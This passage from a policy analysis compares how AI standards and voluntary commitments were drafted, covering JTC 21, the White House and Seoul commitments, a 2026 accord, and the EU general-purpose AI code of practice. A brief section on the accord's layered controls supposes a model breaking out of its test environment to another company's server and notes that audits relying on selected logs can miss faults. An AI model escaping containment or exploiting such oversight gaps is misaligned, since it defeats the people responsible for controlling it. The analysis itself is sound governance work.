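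Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the European Commission about the lack of published minutes and participant lists. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission pointed out that transparency is one of the WTO's principles and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. The exchange illustrates that the WTO's version of transparency allows minutes and participant lists to be kept secret.

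### Missed deadlines and a smaller drafting group

JTC 21's standards were due by August 2025. In April of that year, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN-CENELEC expected the work to continue into 2026. At the time, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, so companies might have to comply before the standards were ready.

A presentation circulated by the Council of the EU attributed the delay to the technical complexity of the standards, the time needed to build consensus, and the number of experts who were new to drafting standards. The third reason is a direct drawback of openness, since newcomers bring knowledge the committee lacked but have to learn its procedures. When Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they also found weaknesses in how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. They had also concluded that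 the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not substitute for the AI Act's rules on quality management, because it uses a different concept of risk.

In autumn 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency steps. On 30 September they postponed new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Two weeks later, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the enquiry was positive. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

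Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people opposed the move. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that, according to ETUC, took the concerns into account.

CEN-CENELEC argued that the process remained open, because the working groups would see each draft for final comments and the public enquiry would go ahead. But working groups that had written the drafts would now only comment on them. The second change, skipping the final vote, may matter more. If a standard skips that vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. Until then, companies may rely on a version with a serious mistake even if someone has reported it.

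An ordinary working group agreed the draft of the first standard to finish, so that standard does not show whether the small drafting group worked. JTC 21's working group on operational matters unanimously approved its draft on quality management on 14 October 2025, the first day of the boards' meeting, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Official Journal cited the finished text, EN 18286:2026, as the first harmonised standard under the AI Act a year after the working group's approval. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. The option to skip the final vote may have saved time.

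By then the EU had postponed the rules themselves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that, under a law that took effect in July 2026, the obligations for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported that when the Commission proposed the delay, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the aim was to have standards and guidelines ready first. The postponement spares companies from guessing what compliance means. But it also makes waiting easier for any participant who would rather not have the rules, which in the waiting game leads to longer delay. There is no public evidence that anyone in JTC 21 stalled for this reason.

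In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time needed to make a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify the use of "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready.

The dispute over secrecy also continued. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this did not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because these have no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In her letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures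 transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Lessons for voluntary codes

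The easiest practice to copy is answering each objection in writing. It needs no vote or public meeting, and it works as well for a code with five signatories as for a standard with 30 countries. It would let outsiders see some of the drafters' reasons, and drafters who have to explain why they rejected a comment are more likely to read it. However, the answers need to come before adoption, and JTC 21's emergency measures weakened that part of the practice.

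Rules on balance are harder to transfer to voluntary AI codes. If five developers could hold no more than a third of the seats, the committee would need at least ten other members. Those ten could outvote the developers on every clause but would still have to persuade them, since a developer that loses the vote can decline to sign.

A smaller group will not necessarily work faster. Simcoe's results suggest that commercial conflict causes delay, and a handful of direct competitors may have more of it than a hundred engineers with little at stake. Each member of a small group is also harder to do without. A developer can try to get around a deadlock by publishing its own safety policy and hoping that others copy it, like the firm in Farrell and Saloner's model that launches without the committee. This is less risky for safety policies than for plugs or file formats, because two different policies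 can both work. But a developer that adopts a costly precaution alone may lose business to one that does not, which a common code is meant to prevent.

Even a four-year procedure is too slow for frontier AI, because developers replace their leading models within months. Drafters of a code can instead adopt a short text with a fixed revision date, provided they do revise it. The EU took a quicker route for general-purpose models by letting developers rely on its code of practice until harmonised standards exist.

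The lack of agreed measurements is a more basic problem. Engineers can test whether a boiler's cutoff works at a given water level, and a committee can then argue about the level. For many AI risks, experts do not agree on what to measure or how a test result relates to actual harm. An open committee can expose this disagreement but can't resolve it by voting. It may instead set requirements for how a company organises its work, such as keeping records and assigning responsibilities, as the first standard from JTC 21 does. Such requirements are useful, but a company could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. A code can go a little further by requiring developers to publish which tests they ran and what they found, which gives later drafters evidence for setting a threshold.

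## AI commitments negotiated privately with companies

The White House in 2023, the British and South Korean governments in 2024, and the White House again in 2026 each published safety promises that they had negotiated privately with AI companies. All three texts were produced much faster than a formal standard. But little of the drafting is on record, so we often know who signed a text but not who wrote it or what concessions anyone made.

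### The White House commitments of July 2023

Several technology executives visited the White House in May 2023 to discuss AI with President Biden, Vice President Harris and other officials, according to *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The administration announced seven companies' commitments on 21 July. If the talks began with the May visit, they took less than twelve weeks, but no public record shows when the drafting started, who wrote the first version or what changed. The White House said that it had consulted a number of other countries, so some foreign governments may have had input that the American public did not.

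The text contains eight promises. The companies would:

- test their models before release, partly with outside experts;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it;
- make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
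- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the best then available. The companies set no deadlines and said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

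Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted that many of their commitments resembled the earlier ones. The second group therefore mostly accepted terms that others had negotiated. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

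The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later. It is not publicly known who wrote the text, who negotiated for each company, or how long the drafting took.

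The drafters had public material to work from. Before the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued its own guide to good practice. By the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a policy that tied precautions to a model's capabilities.

Under the Seoul text, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. In the extreme, a company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks.

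This promise is demanding on paper, but each company chooses its own thresholds. One company could keep the promise by stopping at a model that gives a novice some help with making a pathogen, and another by stopping only at a model that could guide the whole process.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House accord took at most five days if, as reported, it began with Mark Zuckerberg's conversation with Mike Johnson at the state dinner for President Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *Full guest list for Trump's state dinner with Xi* dates the dinner to 24 September, and the signing was on the 29th. But the White House had been consulting executives about frontier AI for months, so some of the ideas may be older.

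There is no official account of who drafted the accord. Gold first reported Zuckerberg's role from one unnamed source, and two others confirmed it, according to Stan. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg its chief architect, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Basu reported that David Sacks credited Trump's leadership, but that does not show who wrote the text.

For *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained a list of 31 people who had said they would come to the lunch before the announcement. The list included Trump, Johnson, ten other officials, and 19 executives and investors, counting Sacks as an investor. None was from a university, a campaign group or an organisation specialising in testing AI models. Some of those listed may not have attended, and the Wall Street Journal put the number of company leaders at 24, according to Lianhe Zaobao's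 *AI界领袖私下质疑阿莫代伊对AI风险警告过于极端*.

According to the same account, Trump and Johnson got the executives to agree to the principles over lunch, and executives and White House staff settled the text afterwards in the Roosevelt Room. Nobody has reported what wording changed after the lunch.

During that session, several executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, reportedly asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why he publicly described the dangers of AI in such extreme terms. Amodei answered that he had to be honest about what the models could do and should not play down the risks. The executives may have been franker with him there than they would have been on camera. But the pressure in the room was to say less about risk, and the exchange reached a newspaper within days. Neither fact would encourage a participant to volunteer an embarrassing incident next time.

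Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who attended without signing. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both earlier texts. Their reasons for not signing this one are not public. They may have objected to the text, run out of time to consult their boards, or not been asked.

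The accord describes four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
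3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the first three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

If a model breaks out of its test environment and reaches another company's server, the first layer should detect and stop it. If the alarm fails, the second layer should find the fault, and the third should catch it if the internal team is careless or under pressure from managers. The fourth layer applies when everyone knows about the fault and the company wants to release the model anyway. However, as Mondaq notes in its analysis, the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

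Layers also help less when they share a weakness. If each of three checks independently missed one fault in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand. But if the auditor relies on logs that the internal team selected, both will miss a fault that isn't in those logs.

### The dates added in December

A meeting on 3 December 2026, 65 days after the signing, set the accord's deadlines. According to CNA, the companies had until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The minimum standards for those controls were due a month later, which was also the target for the board committees to meet and review compliance. xAI had signed the accord, but SpaceX, which Musk also runs, attended the meeting.

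The companies would hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards were due, so at first an auditor might have no agreed standard to check against. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be judging a paying client's controls against rules it had helped design.

Some of these steps are easier to verify than others. A company can name its auditor in a press release, and anyone can check whether the promised announcement appeared on time. The minimum standards are internal, and the reported terms do not oblige companies to publish them, so the public may learn that a company met the deadline but not what standard it set.

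### What each text says about outside testing

All three texts provide for outsiders to examine a company's work. The table compares the terms.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | Testing "carried out in part by independent experts" | Companies should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" |
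| What outsiders examine | The security of AI systems, including biological and cyber risks | The risks of frontier models | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Who counts as independent? | Not defined | Not defined, though the text mentions third parties and governments | Not defined |
| What must the company publish? | Flaws and risks in its technology | A safety framework, including any role for outsiders | Nothing about the audit |
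| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at signing; auditor by 31 December 2026 |

The Seoul wording is the weakest on external evaluation, because a company that decided such evaluation was not appropriate would still have complied. The 2023 wording requires outsiders to do some of the testing, but a company could satisfy "in part" by giving one expert access for an afternoon.

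The 2026 wording is firmer because it requires each company to bring in an auditor. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, under which the auditor assesses the company's controls. This may not involve testing the model. An auditor could confirm that an alarm sounds whenever a model tries to reach the internet without finding out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

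The Associated Press noted in 2023 that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later, Mondaq found that the accord did not address auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or the publication of their results. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will set standards and best practices at regular meetings. How they draft those standards will matter more than the accord's wording, and competition law limits what rivals can agree among themselves.

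### Where the vagueness comes from

All three processes were closed, so comparing them cannot show whether an open process would have avoided these gaps. Closed drafting can produce specific terms, such as the deadline, required document and condition for halting development in the Seoul text. Open drafting does not guarantee detail, as the weaknesses in JTC 21's drafts showed.

The accord was imprecise partly because it was drafted quickly. Five days is not enough time to define an independent auditor, and the missing dates appeared after nine more weeks. The companies and officials still met in private, so the extra precision did not depend on admitting outsiders to the talks. But more than the drafting time had changed, because critics had had two months to point out the missing timeline, and a company would by then have found it embarrassing to withdraw.

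The need for everyone's agreement probably explains more. Zuckerberg told reporters that the aim was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Suppose six companies would accept outside audits of at most ten, eight, six, six, four and one weeks (the numbers are invented). A sponsor that wants all six signatures and a precise minimum cannot ask for more than one week. By giving up one signature, it could get four weeks from the other five. If the text instead says only "an audit", all six can sign, but outsiders won't learn how much their limits differed.

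The third option appeals to a sponsor planning a ceremony. It is sometimes a reasonable choice, because companies willing to do more still can, and a one-week minimum might become the norm. But outsiders then cannot use the word "audit" to hold the reluctant company to anything. The Seoul drafters avoided the problem in another way, by agreeing on a document that every company must write and letting each company decide its contents.

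The most reluctant company has this power because the commitments are voluntary. If a law required all six companies to undergo audits, the sponsor could set four weeks over one company's objection. Defenders of private drafting can say that signatories bind only themselves and may promise as little as they like, which is a reason to permit a vague text but not to rely on it.

Technical uncertainty also contributes, because nobody can write a precise test for a risk that experts do not know how to measure. But it does not excuse imprecision about the auditor's independence, since financial regulation has long had rules on who may audit a company and what other business the auditor may do with it.

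Of the vagueness in the text, closed drafting best explains the failure to correct an obvious gap, the missing definition of "independent". The drafters of 2026 could have read the criticism of the 2023 text, so they did not need an open process to learn that the word needed defining. But nobody had the right to ask them about it and get an answer before they signed. Even a few days of public comment might not have produced a strict definition, since any company could still have refused it, but the drafters would have been obliged to supply one or explain why they had not.

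### Whether companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the eight White House commitments. It used a detailed rubric based on the commitments and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

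A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study could credit only what companies disclosed. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, but it could still let an outsider inspect them and publish the conclusion. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. A company could also earn marks for a well-written policy that its staff ignore.

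The commitments also fit some signatories better than others. A firm that mainly builds software on other companies' models has fewer weights to guard than OpenAI and less to report about frontier capabilities. A low average may therefore partly reflect the government's choice to have very different businesses sign the same text.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check on one point, because each company had to publish a framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published since the summit. The 65 criteria, based on risk management in other safety-critical industries, covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify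 the capabilities at which they would pause development.

These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not compliance with the Seoul text. A company that published a thin framework on time could score 8% and still have kept its promise to publish one. The weak treatment of pausing is closer to a broken promise, because the signatories had agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But a company can argue that it described its thresholds in words and never promised numbers.

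Neither study provides much evidence about whether closed drafting works. Suppose company A promises ten precautions that it already takes and keeps all ten promises, while company B promises ten new ones and keeps six. A scores 100% and B scores 60%, but only B's promises changed what the company did. Private negotiation could produce high scores by letting companies remove whatever they did not already plan to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published the kind of policy the Seoul text required before they agreed to it, so their frameworks are poor evidence that the promise changed their behaviour.

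Companies may also keep a promise for reasons unrelated to how it was drafted. A customer may demand the same precaution, or a regulator may be about to require it. Companies that intend to take precautions are also more likely to sign. To isolate the effect of drafting, we would need to compare similar companies that made equally demanding promises, some drafted in private and others in public. Wang and colleagues' results contain no such comparison because all 16 White House signatories joined a privately negotiated text.

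Broken promises are equally hard to interpret. A company may neglect a commitment because no outsiders helped write it and none are monitoring it, but it may also neglect one written in public if there is no penalty. The low score for model weights suggests a problem with disclosure and enforcement, which drafters in either process could address by adding a reporting duty.

### A closed working group that produced no code

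Failed private talks attract less attention because they produce no text to publish and no ceremony. One failure is on record because the British government had announced the project in advance.

In March 2023, the UK government said that its Intellectual Property Office would produce a code of practice on copyright and AI by the summer. AI developers wanted to train models on books, journalism, music and images, and many owners of those works wanted developers to ask permission and pay. Under the plan, a developer that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. The government added that it might legislate if the two sides did not reach agreement or adopt the code.

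The office convened a working group with members from both sides. According to the Financial Times, it included the BBC, the British Library and the Financial Times itself, along with Microsoft, DeepMind and Stability AI. The group missed the summer deadline. In February 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that the group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

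The talks had much of what supporters of closed drafting ask for. The members met in private, a government department sponsored them, and there was an obvious package to negotiate. The government has not published the group's discussions, so we do not know which terms the group came closest to agreeing on or who refused them.

The copyright group may have failed because of who was in it. The three safety texts needed agreement among companies in the same industry and governments that wanted them to sign. The copyright group also had to satisfy people who believed that developers were already taking their property. Those people could go to court instead, as Getty Images did when it sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. The government's threat to legislate may have made agreement harder, because a side that expected the law to favour it had reason to wait.

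If this explanation is right, privacy contributed less to the successful cases than it seems to have. Negotiators can agree on a text more easily when the people a weak text would harm are not taking part. A code on external testing might have been as hard to settle as the copyright code if the White House had invited independent testers, smaller developers and people worried about unsafe models, and had needed all of them to sign.

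The British government turned to a public consultation on copyright and AI in December 2024. The consultation brought far more people into the argument, but the dispute continued in Parliament in 2025.

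## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union also asked AI developers and copyright holders to work on a single code, and this attempt produced a text. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI took a little over nine months to write and involved far more people than any of the privately negotiated commitments. But developers also met the drafters separately in every round, so the code is better evidence about mixed drafting than about fully open drafting.

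### The code's role under Article 56

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The office may invite national authorities and providers (the companies that place general-purpose models on the market) to take part in the drafting. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work, but the Act gives them no right to participate.

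*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the Commission wanted the code to make compliance easier while other bodies write harmonised standards. Law firms differed on how much protection a signature offers. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* says signatories should benefit from a presumption that they comply, but Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* cautions that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Crowell & Moring's reading fits the Act better, because the Act reserves the presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards.

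The Act also let the Commission proceed without the companies' agreement. It could approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give it "general validity" across the EU. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, when providers' duties began to apply, the Commission could write common rules itself. At least on paper, a company that threatened not to sign therefore had less leverage over the drafters than it would have had in Washington.

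### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office began with a consultation in July 2024, which drew more than 430 responses, and opened the drafting with an online plenary on 30 September. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of serious risks, technical safeguards, and company governance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, public agencies from around the world could follow the plenary as observers. The chairs also met member states' representatives on the AI Board, which advises the Commission.

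| Text | Date | Weeks since the previous step | Written comments due | Scheduled discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 6 | About two weeks later | Working groups from 18 November; provider workshops |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 | 15 January 2025 | Working groups from 13 January; provider workshops from 20 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 12 | 30 March 2025 | Working groups from 17 March; provider workshops from 24 March |
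| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 17 | No further comment round | None on a public draft |

The comment period on the second draft ran over Christmas and New Year. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the governance group would discuss the draft on 16 January and the copyright group on 17 January, one and two days after the deadline. Participants in those groups therefore had to comment without hearing the chairs explain the text.

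In January and March, the provider workshops came a week after the working groups. Providers attended both, so they could hear other participants' objections and then answer them in a meeting those participants could not attend.

### Who could speak and who could only read

Anyone could read the three drafts, but only people the AI Office had admitted could attend the meetings, and not all of them had the same opportunity to speak. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* presents the group's April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. They interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, obtained companies' lobby papers, and compared the second draft with the third. The Commission had not answered their questions by the time they published.

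Their sources described working-group meetings in which participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. People submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, others voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could apply to speak, but sometimes had to do so before seeing the document under discussion. The Commission's announcement of the second draft is more positive and describes spoken feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. The two accounts are compatible, since a meeting can include spoken feedback even if only a few of its hundreds of participants get to speak.

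Participants also found it hard to form alliances. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of the individuals taking part but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find people who might agree with her. Large companies needed such a list less because they already knew each other and belonged to the same trade associations.

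Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitations. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), providers met separately because they are the main companies the code addresses, and the workshops let them discuss its content directly with the chairs. This is a sensible reason to consult them closely, because a provider may be the only participant who knows whether a proposed test is feasible. It does not explain why others with relevant knowledge, such as independent testers, had no comparable meeting.

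According to the campaigners' sources, plenary participants had not received the promised minutes of the provider workshops by April 2025. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained about the opposite imbalance, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Google was right about the numbers. If fifteen companies were nearly half of the providers, there were a little over thirty providers among nearly 400 approved organisations, or about 8%. But participants did not vote on the text, so being outnumbered did the providers little harm, and they had more time with the chairs, which mattered more. *Summary of the AI Act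 Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected instead to the code's content, which it considered overly prescriptive.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any imbalance, telling Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. The claim about channels contradicts the Commission's announcement that providers would have workshops in addition to the plenary. The Commission could have defended the difference in treatment, as it had in October, instead of denying it.

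Other observers objected more to the pace of drafting than to the providers' access. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised the process as inclusive but said that its speed and the technical knowledge it required kept people from following it. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to cover the whole process.

### How three provisions changed

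The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, who must assess "systemic risks". Its copyright chapter applies to all providers of general-purpose models. The table tracks one provision from the safety and security chapter and two from the copyright chapter.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
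| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | Optional, for consideration if foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities | Still off the mandatory list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |
| Training data from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
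| Copyright-infringing output | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Use technical safeguards against it, and forbid infringing uses in the terms of use |

CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from 16 organisations and individuals to the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, explained how the change on discrimination affected other parts of the code. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a general-purpose model, and the tool ranks women's applications lower. Under the third draft, the model's provider might decide that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. Outside assessors would not have to look for it, because they examined only the risks the provider had identified. The provider could also argue that it did not need to tell the recruitment firm about the problem, so the firm would have to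 discover it without access to the model's training.

The letter also responds to the explainer in which the chairs gave their reasons for the change. One reason was to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. The chairs' supporters argued that discrimination arises mainly when someone builds a model into a product, and that systemic risks must result from a model's advanced capabilities. The signatories answered that the Act requires model providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, even if other companies have duties too, and that its definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights.

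The explainer is a good example of transparency of reasons, since outsiders knew the chairs' arguments and could challenge them while the text could still change. It also shows how a closed process can influence an open one. It cited the frameworks of nine companies, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments and so had to publish such a document by February 2025, a month before the third draft appeared. These companies had decided for themselves which risks to include in their frameworks, which then served as a model for a code that hundreds of organisations were supposed to shape.

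The final text only partly addressed the signatories' objection. It lists four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also search for other risks, but they decide whether they have found any. Discrimination and child sexual abuse material appear only as examples that providers must consider in that search.

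A non-profit employee told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Google and Microsoft argued that the second draft would reverse the burden of proof by making them demonstrate compliance. Writers' groups said they could not prove a violation without title-by-title disclosure of training data, because they could not tell which works a company had used. The third draft also weakened a promise to publish information about how providers respect copyright holders' requests to opt out.

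The disclosure that writers most wanted, however, was the summary of training data that the Act requires providers to publish. The AI Office, not the chairs, wrote the template for that summary in a separate process. Participants could comment on the office's preliminary ideas until the end of January 2025. A group might therefore win an argument about transparency in the working group without affecting the template.

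The final code has five copyright measures, according to both UGGC Avocats and EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Under the third draft, providers were still asked to make some effort to check third parties' datasets, but none of the five measures UGGC Avocats lists requires such checks. However, the final wording on infringing output is firmer than the third draft's.

The final code kept outside evaluation and defines it more precisely than the White House and Seoul texts do. Signatories to the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. Exceptions apply if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if a provider cannot find suitable evaluators despite searching early. The duty to inform the public is looser. Providers need to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports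 only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Whether the companies caused the changes

The campaigners' best evidence concerns discrimination. In papers addressed to member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that it should become an optional risk, and in the third draft it did. The companies had evidently coordinated or copied from a common source. But any effect the papers had may have come through governments rather than through the provider workshops.

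Between the second and third drafts, participants sent written comments, the working groups and providers met, and the chairs consulted member states. In February, Meta said that it would not sign, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked EU regulation at the AI summit in Paris. The Trump administration threatened tariffs over European penalties on technology companies. Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Any of these events, or the arguments in the chairs' explainer, could have persuaded the chairs to make the code less demanding.

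Successful requests are also weak evidence of special influence. Suppose companies and campaigners each asked for 100 changes and each got 30. An investigator who had only the companies' papers would find 30 successful requests and might conclude that companies had controlled the drafting. To test that claim, we would need to compare everyone's requests with the final text and allow for how much each request would have changed the code.

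The Commission holds the material for such a comparison. Mateus Carvalho, an outside researcher studying participation in the drafting, had to file a legal request for it in December 2025, five months after the code's publication. AsktheEU, a website for such requests, published the correspondence. His list of the documents the Commission held includes about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second, and minutes of five workshops. The Commission had promised these minutes to participants during the drafting. It proposed that he narrow his request to 15 documents. He objected that this was too few for research, and the Commission later sent him several batches of files.

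There is even less evidence that the drafters traded one provision for another, and nobody involved has publicly described such a trade. In the last round, the drafters dropped the measure on third parties' datasets, which companies disliked, and strengthened the one on infringing output, as writers wanted. These changes are consistent with a compromise between the two groups, but the drafters could also have made each change for its own reasons. For example, a company can control what its model produces more easily than it can investigate how someone else collected a dataset.

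Several participants described a different bargain, in which companies would sign in return for a lighter text. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, so the drafters had to give them enough to get them to sign. The letter to Virkkunen expressed the same fear. This bargain explains the general direction of the third draft better than a trade between clauses does. It also gave campaigners a hard choice. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they expected an even weaker code without them, although their presence helped the Commission call the process inclusive.

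In confidential lobby papers, Microsoft and Google made much the same complaint as Meta made in public, that the code went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation. Privacy did not lead the two companies to present a different case, which is a small piece of evidence about candour. They may have been franker in the workshops, but the lobby papers give no reason to assume so.

### The last round

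After comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final version in private. It was not finished by the 2 May deadline, which added to the suspicion. At the end of April, the Commission confirmed receiving a letter from the US mission to the EU that objected to the code. The letter came too late to influence the third draft but could have influenced the final version.

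The most serious accusation came from Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), who wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. They give no source for the claim about access. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, a non-profit that took part in the drafting.

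If they are right, the last round undid some of the benefit of the earlier ones. Other participants had commented on a draft that was now out of date, and only the companies could respond to the new one. The drafters could have kept the meetings closed and still reduced this problem by publishing a fourth draft, or a list of changes with reasons, a few weeks before adoption.

The round weakened parts of the text, but the new wording on fundamental rights and infringing output moved towards what campaigners and writers had asked for. These gains may have come from their earlier comments, the late civil society workshop or members of the European Parliament, who had also protested to Virkkunen. Drafters working in private can still listen to outsiders, but outsiders then have to infer from the text whether they did.

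### Two complaints to the Ombudsman

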